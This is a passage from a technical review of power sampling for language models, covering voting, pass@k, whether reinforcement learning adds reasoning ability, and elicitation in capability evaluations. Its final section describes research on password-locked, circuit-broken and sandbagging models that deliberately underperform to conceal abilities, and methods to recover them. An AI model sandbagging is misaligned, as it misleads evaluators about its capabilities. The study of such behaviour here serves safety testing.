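| | Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4 | 72.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| | Ministral-8B | 36.0 | 43.2 | 39.3 | 43.7 |

Power weighting scored below the plain vote in seven of the nine settings, by up to 18.5 points. It also beat a single ordinary answer in seven of the nine, so a comparison that leaves out the plain vote can make it look like an improvement. The smallest loss on LiveAoPSBench was only nine problems and could be chance, but power weighting scored below the plain vote in all six results on mathematics and physics.

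In a LiveAoPSBench setting that Yang and colleagues present as representative, the correct answers' typical share of the weight rose from 43% to 46%, but the correct answer went from leading its strongest rival by 13 points to trailing it by 7. This is the same pattern as in the worked example.

These results are weaker evidence about power sampling than fresh power samples would give, because the experiment only reweighted ordinary answers. It weighted each answer by p(x)³ to estimate results for alpha = 4. The estimate becomes exact as the number of samples grows, but eight is very few. Answers could run to 16,384 tokens, so their log-probabilities probably differed by a lot, and one answer would often have held almost all the weight. The vote would then be close to choosing the most likely of the eight answers (Best-of-8 by total likelihood), which favors short texts. That might explain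 why Nemotron scored lower with power weighting than with a single answer on two benchmarks.

Yang and colleagues did test voting on real power samples, using 1,118 questions from another benchmark, MoreHopQA. They compared a vote over eight separate Power-SMC runs, each with eight candidates, with a weighted vote over the eight candidates from a single run. The two methods chose the same answer 99.6% of the time, and the single run was 7.4 times as fast. But both got about 91% of the questions right, which left little room for disagreement. Neither method reweighted ordinary samples, so the check supports voting within one Power-SMC run but not the estimates in the table.

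The models also had training beyond pretraining and received their usual chat prompts, so the size of the effect in true base models is still unknown.

### The same alpha sharpens some questions much more than others

The second cause that Yang and colleagues identify is "dose mismatch". Raising alpha from 1 to 4 multiplies the relative weight of two texts by e^(3 × gap), where the gap is the difference in their log-probabilities. This factor is 1.8 for a gap of 0.2 and about 400 for a gap of 2. The same alpha can therefore leave the answers to one question almost as varied as before and reduce the answers to another question to a single text.

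For alpha just above 1, the shift away from the base model is

KL(π_α ‖ p) ≈ (α − 1)²/2 × variance of log p(x),

with the variance taken under the base model. If the log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 1 on one question and 5 on another, raising alpha to 1.1 shifts the second distribution about 25 times as far (0.125 against 0.005). The approximation doesn't hold at alpha = 4, but it identifies what to measure: how widely the log-probabilities of a question's answers spread.

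A large shift can help or hurt, depending on the covariance between correctness and log-probability. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, rewrite that covariance in terms of P, the chance that one power sample is correct:

rate of change of P as alpha rises = P × (1 − P) × (mean log p(x) of correct answers − mean log p(x) of wrong ones).

In the worked example, this last difference starts at +1.8 because most wrong paths are very unlikely. Sharpening soon removes those paths, and the remaining wrong path is more likely than any correct one. The difference then turns negative, so accuracy peaks at 59% near alpha = 2.2 and falls at higher alpha.

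Xiao and colleagues tested whether the best alpha varies between questions by running the Metropolis-Hastings sampler with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 20 MATH500 questions, at five values of alpha from 1 to 16. Average accuracy was 17 points lower with alpha = 4 throughout than with the best value for each question, and 13 points lower with alpha = 2. These gaps are somewhat overstated, because the best of five noisy scores tends to be high partly by chance. Still, the alpha that works best across a benchmark can be a poor choice for many of its questions.

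### The rank-based repair

The repair that Yang and colleagues propose, Relative-Rank SoftSat, replaces log-probability with rank. For each answer in the pool, the program does the following:

1. Compute u, the fraction of answers in the pool that are no more likely than this one. With eight answers, u runs from 1/8 to 1.
2. Compute a gain of 1 − (1 − min(u/0.75, 1))². This rises quickly for low ranks and stays at 1 from u = 0.75 upwards.
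3. Give the answer a weight of e raised to the gain, rescale the weights to average 1, and keep them between 0.75 and 17.
4. Add up the weights behind each final answer and return the answer with the largest total.

Using ranks addresses dose mismatch because ranks have the same spacing on every question. The flat top addresses coverage mismatch because it gives the most likely text no more weight than the next few. When applied to the probabilities in the worked example, the gain gives the correct answer 38% and its strongest rival 17%, so the correct answer still leads.

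The repair reuses the eight answers and the log-probabilities that the software has already computed, so the model doesn't have to generate more text. Compared with the plain vote, it scored higher in five settings, the same in one and lower in three, by at most 1.0 point. It nearly eliminated the large losses that power weighting caused.

The repair is also very close to a plain vote. With eight answers of different likelihoods, the weights range only from 0.75 to about 1.15. Three votes always beat two, and a 4–3 result can flip only if the four votes come from the four least likely answers and the three from the three most likely. On mathematics and physics, the repair does little more than break ties by likelihood, and its average gain over the plain vote is 0.1 points. The gains on BigCodeBench are more promising, at 0.2 to 1.5 points. The vote there uses ModeX, which looks for the dominant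 group of similar responses instead of exact matches, and small weights can have more influence on it.

The best strength also depends on the number of samples. For Ministral on BigCodeBench, the best multiplier on the gain rose from 0.25 with four samples to 2 with 32. Anyone using the repair with more samples would need to retune the strength on separate problems.

### What pass@k leaves out

Karan and Du's pass@k curves don't rule out a loss of variety, because pass@k depends only on how often samples are correct. In the worked example, pass@8 rises from 97.2% to 99.5% at alpha = 4, while the accuracy of the eight-sample vote falls from 74% to 47%. A high pass@k shows that the model can still produce correct answers, but it doesn't measure how many different ways the model reaches them or whether the wrong answers agree with one another.

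Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, give an example. Suppose 8 of 20 stored answers are correct, and a program draws nine of the 20 at random and picks the most common answer. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if all 12 wrong answers are the same, and 97.8% of the time if they are all different. Both cases have the same right and wrong marks, and so the same pass@k at every k, which is another reason to save the answers themselves.

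Voting can also fail with ordinary samples. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, describe a "modal ceiling" on the accuracy of a vote. As the number of samples grows, accuracy approaches the fraction of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct. On a problem where the most common answer is wrong, pass@k rises towards 100% while the vote's accuracy falls towards zero.

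Among 256 stored answers per MATH500 problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, at least one was correct on 88% of problems. The vote was right on only 45%, compared with about 27% for a single sample, and had reached that level by about 64 samples. The correct answer had an outright majority on just 20% of problems. In most of the other problems the vote got right, the correct answer won because the wrong answers were scattered, an advantage that sharpening can remove.

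Multiple-choice questions have few wrong options, so wrong answers are more likely to agree. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 answers to each GPQA Diamond question from two small models. Voting raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered its accuracy on 56.6% of the questions. It raised Llama-3-8B's average from 27.3% to 31.3% but lowered its accuracy on 65.7% of the questions. The averages rose because accuracy increased greatly on a minority of questions.

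Strong agreement among samples didn't reliably show that the winning answer was correct. In the group with the most agreement, the winning answer was correct only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Stopping after eight samples if they mostly agreed saved computation, but scored almost the same as always voting over 64.

### One sharpened answer or an ordinary vote

The type of answer matters most. Arzhantsev and colleagues compared single samples, power samples at alpha = 4, and a 32-sample vote on two Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before answering. HumanEval+ is HumanEval with stricter tests, and LiveCodeBench contains recent programming-contest problems.

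| Model | Benchmark | One ordinary answer | One power sample | Vote over 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH500 | 80.6% | 76.2% | 92.0% |
| | HumanEval+ | 72.2% | 71.3% | 75.6% |
| | LiveCodeBench | 22.7% | 23.4% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH500 | 70.9% | 69.4% | 84.8% |
| | HumanEval+ | 84.3% | 89.0% | 88.4% |
| | LiveCodeBench | 26.6% | 30.3% | 27.4% |

The vote scores much higher on mathematics, where a program can recognise equivalent answers. Results are mixed on code, where answers are hard to match. Marginal sharpening avoids the matching problem by sampling several lines of reasoning and then writing one answer whose tokens are likely under all of them. It scored within two points of the vote on mathematics. Its best configuration scored above both other methods on code. With an 8,192-token limit, it took Qwen3-4B 3 minutes per HumanEval+ problem, compared with 115 minutes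 for power sampling.

I would therefore start with a vote over ordinary samples whenever final answers are short and a program can compare them. A few dozen samples are usually enough, but more are needed when the leading answers are nearly tied. At alpha = 4 in the worked example, the top two are so close that it would take thousands of votes to tell which one leads. One power sample makes more sense when the output is a program, a proof or a piece of prose, or when the model's most likely texts have been right more often than its most common answers in trials on separate problems.

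A tester can run a rough version of that trial with one set of ordinary samples. The tester records each sample's final answer and the log-probability of its text, then scores the most common answer and the answer from the most likely text. The second score only approximates power sampling's score, but if it is far below the first, power sampling, which takes more compute, is unlikely to beat the vote.

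Xiao and colleagues have the most encouraging result for voting over power samples. Their method adjusts alpha for each question, raising it when answers that agree with others also tend to be more likely, and then votes over the samples drawn at the final value. It scored 81.4% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with the 78.9% that Ji and colleagues got from a vote over 16 ordinary samples. But it draws 12 Metropolis-Hastings samples per question, which takes roughly ten times as many tokens as that vote. The paper labels its score pass@1, compares it with methods that return one sample, and includes no vote at a fixed alpha, so the gain could come from voting, adjusting alpha or both.

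## Judging whether the gain shows a hidden ability

Power sampling can raise a pass@1 score in two ways. The model may succeed more often on problems it already solves in some ordinary attempts, or it may solve problems on which ordinary sampling almost always fails. The second kind of gain is much better evidence of an ability that standard tests missed, because repeated ordinary sampling would reveal the abilities behind the first.

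A benchmark average can't show whether power sampling solves new problems or just solves the same ones more often, so a tester has to compare results on individual problems. Even then, a few failures are weak evidence that ordinary sampling can't solve a problem. A model that solves a problem in 25% of attempts still has a 10% chance of failing eight times in a row. If a power sampler solves some problems that eight ordinary samples missed, another eight ordinary samples might have solved them too. A tester needs that second batch as a control.

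Comparing power sampling with ordinary sampling at equal numbers of attempts favours power sampling, because each of its answers takes much more computation. At Karan and Du's settings, producing eight Metropolis-Hastings (MH) answers of 679 tokens each requires generating about as many tokens as 116 ordinary answers. The published pass@k comparisons mostly don't adjust for this difference.

### When sharpening hides the correct answer

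Suppose a model can give only two responses to a problem, a correct one with probability 0.05 and a wrong one with probability 0.95.

| Alpha | Chance that one sample is correct | Chance that 100 samples include a correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 99.4% |
| 1.5 | 1.2% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.28% | 24% |
| 4 | 0.0008% | 0.08% |

At alpha = 4, the probability of the correct text falls below 0.00001. It would take about 90,000 power samples to have an even chance of seeing it, while 100 ordinary samples almost always contain it. Failure under power sampling is therefore not evidence that a model lacks an ability.

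The result changes if the wrong answers' 0.95 is spread equally over many texts:

| Number of wrong texts | Probability of each | Power sample correct, alpha = 2 | Power sample correct, alpha = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.28% | 0.0008% |
| 10 | 0.095 | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| 19 | 0.05 | 5% | 5% |
| 51 | 0.019 | 12% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.0095 | 22% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 0.00095 | 73% | 99.99% |

With 19 wrong texts, all 20 texts are equally likely and sharpening changes nothing. With more than 19, the correct text is the most likely one and sharpening helps. At alpha = 4, the correct text becomes more probable than all the wrong texts combined if there are at least 51 wrong texts. This is the pivotal-token condition that Karan and Du derived, with ε = 0.05 and ε′ = 0.95.

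Even the best row in this table shows only a gain in reliability, since the model already solved the problem in one attempt out of 20. As an example of a gain in reach, suppose the correct text has probability 0.0001 and a million equally likely wrong texts share the rest. Then 256 ordinary samples include the correct text only 2.5% of the time, while a single draw from the power distribution at alpha = 4 is correct 99% of the time, although a real sampler would still have to find that text. The clearest sign of a hidden ability would be a set of problems like this one, where hundreds of ordinary samples fail and the power sampler repeatedly succeeds.

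### Pass@k with power sampling

Karan and Du plotted pass@k for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond. Power sampling scored higher than the GRPO model at almost every k above 1. Its initial lead over the base model disappeared at large k. Ji and colleagues saw the same pattern with their lookahead sampler, which was ahead of the base model at one, two and four attempts and about level with it from eight to 16.

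Power sampling's curve meets the base model's, which suggests that it mostly solves the same problems in fewer attempts. If it had solved many problems that the base model couldn't, its curve should have stayed higher for longer. Power sampling compares better with GRPO, whose curve flattened early on MATH500 and GPQA. On those benchmarks, power sampling gained reliability without losing as much of the range of problems it could solve. On HumanEval, GRPO stayed above the base model until k = 16. Karan and Du suggest this may be because a programming task accepts many different solutions.

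One example shows that such a gain can come from an ordinary skill. The problem asks for the remainder when −11,213,141 is divided by 18. The power-sampled answer does the long division correctly, while the GRPO model adds up the digits, a shortcut that works for 9 but not for 18. If a model can do long division, ordinary sampling would probably show it too.

Talwar and colleagues found one hint of a gain in reach when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards the power distribution and measured pass@k on MATH500. Pass@k fell as alpha rose, but mild sharpening (alpha = 1.5) improved it at large k. They conclude that mild sharpening brings out reasoning that the model already has but rarely samples.

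Tan's slides, *Reasoning with RL vs Sampling*, help explain why mild and strong sharpening could have opposite effects. Pass@N rises mainly when solutions with a base probability near 1/N become more likely. At 256 attempts, doubling a success rate of 1 in 256 raises the chance of solving the problem from 63% to 87%. Doubling a rate of 10% makes no visible difference, because the model would almost certainly solve the problem anyway. Mild sharpening can make some rare solutions more likely by shifting probability to them from even less likely texts, whereas at alpha = 4 a few dominant texts usually take so much of the probability that rare solutions become less likely.

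This result is still weak evidence about base models. The model had instruction training, and the extra training may have changed more than the sharpness of its distribution. The trained model also sampled at a lower temperature, 1/α or 0.67, which might account for some of the improvement. Power-SMC had poor pass@k in the same experiment, but Talwar and colleagues drew its answers from the related candidates of a single run, so that result doesn't measure pass@k for independent runs.

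### Base models with hundreds of attempts

The broader case for hidden ability comes from work on reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

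The sets of problems each model solved also show that training mostly made existing successes more frequent. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a range of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, a different starting model solved 23. Its trained version solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

The claim that base models overtake trained ones depends on how long the training lasts. Yue and colleagues followed one GRPO run on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark, and tested it on 821 others and on MATH500:

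| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 steps, the trained model was far more reliable, but its reach had barely changed. In a comparison of six training algorithms, pass@256 on Omni-MATH ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, with some scores above the base model's and some below. On MATH500, all six scored slightly higher than the base model. These results are good evidence that ordinary RLVR adds little reach, but weaker evidence that it reduces reach. The later decline may simply be due to repeated training on the same problems, since at 128 problems per step the run went through its 2,000 training problems nearly 29 times.

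Yue and colleagues also measured how well the base model predicts the trained model's answers. For 16 answers to each of two AIME problems, they computed perplexity, a measure of how surprising the average token is. The trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, so they conclude that the base model could already have produced them. But an average over a long answer can hide a crucial but unlikely step. A single token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token answer by only 1.4%, yet the base model would almost never write that answer.

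Lucky guesses are a further problem with large k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses include the right answer 23% of the time, and 1,024 include it 64% of the time. Real wrong answers aren't random, but a model that gives more varied answers has more chances to guess right, and base models give more varied answers than trained ones. Base models may therefore get some of the problems they seem able to solve right by luck.

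Yue and colleagues checked whether luck could explain their results. They read solutions by hand and removed 12 AIME problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, and the curves kept the same shape. Their results on code, where luck has almost no effect, also followed the pattern.

A model trained on reasoning written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 (distillation) stayed well above its base model at every number of attempts. Pass@k can therefore detect new ability when training adds it, so the absence of a similar effect from RLVR is more convincing evidence that RLVR doesn't add new ability.

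### Power sampling on harder problems

The most direct test of whether power sampling extends a model's reach is from October 2026. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran the MH sampler on three base models with alpha = 4 and ten steps per block. They compared it with greedy decoding, with sampling at temperature 0.6, and with versions of the same models that they had trained with GRPO. Every method had a limit of 8,192 tokens. Sampling and MH each had eight runs, and greedy decoding had one:

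| Benchmark | Model | Greedy | Temperature 0.6 | MH | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.8% | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| | Qwen3-8B-Base | 74.6% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 89.3% |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 46.8% | 46.2% | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B-Base | 16.7% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| | Qwen3-8B-Base | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Base | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
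| | Qwen3-8B-Base | 23.3% | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

On MATH500, MH gained 2.35 to 3.50 points over sampling at temperature 0.6, which is 18% to 27% of the gain from GRPO. Karan and Du's sampler had come close to their own GRPO models. The GRPO baseline here is stronger and was trained on DAPO-Math-17k, which has many more problems than the MATH training split.

Zhang and colleagues then counted the MATH500 problems that Qwen3-4B-Base solved at least once in eight tries. Ordinary sampling solved 408, including ten that MH missed, and MH solved 400, including two that ordinary sampling missed. If neither method had an advantage, a split at least as uneven as ten to two would occur about 4% of the time.

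These counts show that MH was more reliable than ordinary sampling but solved slightly fewer problems. On the problems each method solved at least once, ordinary sampling was right in 87% of attempts and MH in 92%. Sixteen ordinary samples solved about 83% of the problems, while eight MH answers solved 80% and took far more tokens. On this benchmark, a tester looking for hidden abilities would have done better to draw more ordinary samples.

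MH gave no consistent gain on AIME. Its best result was with Qwen3-4B-Base on the 2025 problems, where it got 33 of 240 attempts right, compared with 23 for ordinary sampling. That was level with greedy decoding. On the 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, the same model scored 10.0% with both MH and ordinary sampling. Qwen3-8B-Base did worse with MH than with ordinary sampling or greedy decoding on both sets of problems.

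The share of responses without a final answer also rose, from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. This is consistent with the power distribution's preference for repetition in texts that have to continue, but the proposals at temperature 1/4 could also cause it. A row for sampling at temperature 1/4 would help separate these explanations, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

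Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that revises text only where a classifier predicts the base and trained models will disagree most. With 16 tries per problem, it solved 29 of the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 at least once, while ordinary sampling solved 36.

The length limit may hide a small gain, which is one of several reasons not to read this as a general failure of sharpening. Across the 120 problems, Qwen3-4B-Base was right in about 11% of attempts with MH and 10% with ordinary sampling. Among answers that reached a conclusion, roughly 14% were right with MH and 11% with ordinary sampling, though the unfinished answers probably belong to harder problems.

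The settings may also be poorly suited to long answers. The sampler divided its token limit into 16 blocks, as Karan and Du's did, so each block was probably 512 tokens long instead of 192 but still had only ten steps. The log-probabilities of long answers also differ more from one another, so alpha = 4 sharpens the distribution more strongly. Karan and Du chose that value on MATH500, and a lower one might work better on AIME.

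Each year's AIME has only 30 problems. Even on all 120 problems from four years, the base model's score ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3% between runs, so differences of a point or two mean little. A better sampler may also help. Parallel tempering beat ordinary sampling on AIME with the post-trained Qwen3-8B, although only by three or four problems.

The experiment does show that a procedure can improve a model's scores on MATH500 but fail to improve the same model's scores on harder problems. Even on MATH500, scores can improve without any increase in the number of problems solved.

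### Borrowing the trained model's choices

Zhang and colleagues next asked what the trained model does that the base model doesn't. Both models received the same text, and when their most likely next tokens differed, the program used the trained model's token. Otherwise, it sampled from the base model. About 4% of the tokens came from the trained model.

On the 120 AIME problems with Qwen3-4B-Base, this recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1 from reinforcement learning, with a 95% interval of 77% to 109%. On MATH500, the figures for the three pairs of models were 107%, 89% and 87%. The other tests on AIME used simpler changes:

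| Change to the base model | AIME pass@1 | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0% |
| Start every answer with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Start every answer with "Alright, I" | 11.6% | 17% |
| Start with "Alright", then use the base model's likeliest token wherever the models disagree | 14.7% | 51% |
| Use the trained model's token wherever the models disagree | 18.4% | 90.5% |
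| Full trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

The study's clearest evidence of latent ability comes from forcing the opening word of the base model's answers. The trained model nearly always begins its answers with "Alright, I have this problem". The program forced only the first of these words and the base model wrote the rest, so the reasoning came from the base model. The number of problems it solved at least once in 16 tries rose from 36 to 42. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, since adding the word "I" halved the gain in pass@1.

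Power sampling may have missed this ability because its target distribution favours short texts. On AIME, the trained model's answers averaged 6,504 tokens, compared with 3,248 for the base model. If hard problems need long answers in which the model checks its work, power sampling makes those answers less likely. Changing the prompt or opening does not introduce this bias.

The later replacements are harder to interpret. After the same opening, they added another 5.2 points (interval 3.1 to 7.6). Using the base model's most likely token where the two models disagreed gave only 1.5 of those points, so most of the benefit came from the trained model's specific token choices.

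Four per cent of a 6,217-token answer is roughly 250 tokens. Of the 9,099 replacements that changed the text in 38 successful answers Zhang and colleagues examined, about three-quarters were ordinary changes of wording, and 202 changed a number. Such choices can carry information about how to solve the problem. The experiment therefore shows where the trained model contributes, but not whether the base model already had the ability to make the same contribution.

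More frequent pauses to reflect don't fully explain the contribution. The trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at certain headings lowered its score from 10.0% to 4.5%. Pausing seems to help only when something needs checking.

Zhang and colleagues also drew hundreds of answers per problem to measure reach. These are the pass@k scores for the 4-billion-parameter model on the same 120 problems:

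| Attempts | Base model | Trained model | Base model with borrowed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The base model had caught up with the trained one by 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but it hadn't overtaken it by a wide margin, as base models did in some of their comparisons. This training run went through its problems only three or four times, which may have helped preserve the range of problems the trained model could solve.

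The combination of the two models did best at 256 attempts, leading the trained model by 6.1 points (interval 0.8 to 11.0) and the base model by 5.9 points (interval −0.3 to 10.7). The second interval includes zero, so the combination may not have improved on the base model. Choosing one model or the other for each whole answer gave only 61.5%, which suggests that the benefit comes from mixing the two within an answer.

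At 256 attempts, lucky guesses could affect all of these scores, and more varied answers give more chances for one. In 16 attempts, the combination gave 8.8 different final answers on average, compared with 8.0 for the trained model and 9.4 for the base model. Luck could therefore explain some of the combination's lead over the trained model, but not its lead over the base model.

### Whether reinforcement learning can add ability

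The argument for power sampling began with the idea that reinforcement learning mainly sharpens what a base model can already do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against that idea. The study used five starting models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, some of which had already been trained further after pretraining. Its curriculum method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

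The method addresses the lack of any training signal when every answer in a GRPO group is wrong. Each of its three rounds has the following steps:

1. The model makes up to 256 attempts at each problem, with three random seeds, to find out which problems are at the edge of its reach.
2. A teacher model writes worked solutions to 20 problems, ten that the model solves only after many attempts and ten just beyond its reach.
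3. The model trains briefly on these solutions.
4. GRPO then trains it on a range of problems chosen to include both difficult ones and ones it can sometimes solve.

If a model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, a group of eight answers has about a 3% chance of containing a correct one. The worked solutions are meant to raise that rate enough for reinforcement learning to improve it further. Cai and colleagues found that both pass@1 and average pass@256 improved on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500.

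The new ability may have come from the teacher. Yue and colleagues had already argued that distillation, unlike RLVR, expands the range of problems a model can solve. The new study's main comparison includes the starting model, ordinary RLVR and the full method, but no model trained only on the teacher's solutions, so it can't show how much reinforcement learning added to the effect of those solutions. Still, three rounds use only about 60 worked solutions, far fewer than distillation normally needs, so a combination of distillation and reinforcement learning is a reasonable explanation.

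The size of the improvement is also less certain than the average suggests. If MATH500 was already above 95% at 256 attempts, as it was for Yue and colleagues, its score could rise by less than 5 points. Most of the gain would then have to come from the two AIME tests, which would each need to rise by about 12 points or more, or around four problems. Averaging over five models makes the result more reliable, but 256 attempts also give a model many chances to guess the right answer.

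Cai and colleagues cite two other kinds of evidence that reinforcement learning can add ability. In some studies, longer and carefully controlled training extended what a model could solve. Yue and colleagues instead saw a decline over 450 steps, but this may be because their training set was small. Other studies judged the reasoning as well as the final answer, and found that RLVR encouraged correct reasoning. Checking the reasoning matters because a base model can match a trained one on pass@256 partly by reaching right answers for wrong reasons.

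Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods. They suggest that better exploration, or training in which a model acts and gets feedback over several turns, might produce new abilities. Zhang and colleagues likewise say their combined model doesn't prove that reinforcement learning created reasoning unavailable to the base model. A finite number of attempts can't show everything a model is able to write.

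Until researchers settle this dispute, a sampler that matches a trained model's score may still be missing solutions that the training added.

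## Using and reporting the method in a capability evaluation

### What elicitation means

An evaluator checking a model for dangerous abilities needs to know both what it does by default and what a determined user could get it to do. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the latter. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as training with five to twenty times more compute.

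*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt gets it to do so. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt isn't, because the prompt then supplies the capability. Power sampling is reasonable by this standard because it adds only computation on the model's own probabilities.

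A score from one decoding setting is a lower bound on ability. Karan and Du's MATH500 scores for Qwen2.5-7B ranged from 49.8% to 70.6% depending on the decoding setting, with the same weights. The lowest score therefore understated the model's ability, and the highest may too. A score isn't a valid lower bound if the correct answers come from lucky guesses or memorised solutions, or if the evaluator picked the best of many settings on the test problems.

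Safety decisions usually need an upper bound on what a model might achieve in a deployment, and Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines elicitation as a procedure that provides one. When the concern is misuse, the evaluator has to argue that the testers are at least as capable as the people who might misuse the model. Power sampling belongs in such a test if those people could run it, which they can with an open model's weights but not through a hosted chatbot that returns only text.

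### What the guidance recommends

METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, published an example set of elicitation guidelines. In outline, evaluators should:

1. Fine-tune the model at least for following instructions, using tools and acting on its own.
2. Give it good tools, including a command line, room to reason step by step and a way to manage tasks that exceed its context length.
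3. Find and fix the main causes of failure on a separate set of development tasks.
4. Run the test tasks, correcting trivial failures but leaving real ones.
5. Read every test run that fell short, and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically.

METR's only suggestion about sampling is that an agent could use more computation to generate better actions. AISI lists access to tools, prompts that encourage planning, choosing the best of several responses, programs that guide the model through repeated attempts, and groups of model instances that criticise each other. Its list doesn't include fine-tuning.

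Neither METR's steps nor AISI's list mentions power sampling or any other method of sampling from a sharpened distribution over whole texts. The closest method mentioned is choosing the best of several responses. The omission doesn't mean either body rejected power sampling. METR wrote its recommendations before Karan and Du's paper and calls them informed guesses, and its *autonomy evals guide* labels the whole collection version 0.1.

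METR sorts failures into three kinds, which can help evaluators interpret a gain from power sampling. "Spurious" failures, such as a badly formatted answer, have an easy fix that works on almost any task. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, have no obvious fix. "Tradeoffs" have a fix that helps on some tasks and can hurt on others. An evaluator should read and sort the problems that changed from wrong to right. If most of the original failures were formatting errors at temperature 1, a lower temperature would have fixed them without extra compute. Alpha looks like a tradeoff, because a value that helps on MATH500 can fail on harder problems.

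### Power sampling among the alternatives

| Method | What the evaluator needs | When it can miss an ability |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompts, or worked examples in the prompt | Text access | Nobody finds the right prompt |
| Prefill (writing the first words of the answer) | The ability to continue a partial answer | The model changes course later |
| Repeated sampling with a checker | Text access and a reliable way to mark answers | Success is too rare for the number of attempts |
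| Fine-tuning on a few examples | Weights or a fine-tuning service, and good demonstrations | Nobody can demonstrate the task well |
| Reinforcement learning | Weights or a training service, and a way to mark answers | The model almost never succeeds at the start |
| Power sampling | Token probabilities and the ability to continue a partial answer | Wrong texts are likelier than correct ones |

Power sampling is most useful when the evaluator has neither a checker nor demonstrations. If a checker exists, repeated sampling is usually better, because it can find rare correct answers that sharpening would make rarer. Repeated sampling is also the realistic measure when an attacker could recognise success, for example by running a program to see whether it works.

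Power sampling sharpens whatever distribution the prompt produces, so it doesn't replace work on the prompt. A better prompt can make a rare answer common before any sharpening. Evaluators should therefore improve the prompt first and then compare samplers on the improved version.

### Models with a concealed ability

Researchers can test an elicitation method on a model in which they have deliberately hidden an ability. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without the password. Their tasks included programming, competition mathematics, criticism of faulty code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

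Fine-tuning on good demonstrations recovered most of the hidden performance. One demonstration was often enough on tasks with long answers, while MMLU took a few hundred. Demonstrations from one part of a subject usually recovered performance on the rest of it too. One example can hardly teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the ability.

Reinforcement learning recovered most of the performance on programming and code criticism when answers could be graded but no demonstrations were available. It did worse on mathematics because the locked model imitated a weak model that was so poor at the task that training found few correct solutions to reinforce. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that training may find even fewer when abilities are hidden naturally.

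A newer study found that prompting sometimes works better than fine-tuning. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tested models that underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Some had instructions to answer badly. Others were password-locked or "circuit-broken" models of the kinds Hofstätter and colleagues built for *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Circuit breaking disrupts a model's internal representations when it meets the material it should withhold. These are the accuracies after each kind of elicitation, with MMLU scores for the instructed models:

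| Concealment | Model | Prefill | Five examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning (LoRA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Mistral-24B | 30.8% | 15.6% | 64.9% |
| | Qwen3-32B | 67.8% | 73.0% | 57.1% |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | 42.3% | 51.3% | 60.1% |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 27.8% | 20.0% | 74.5% |
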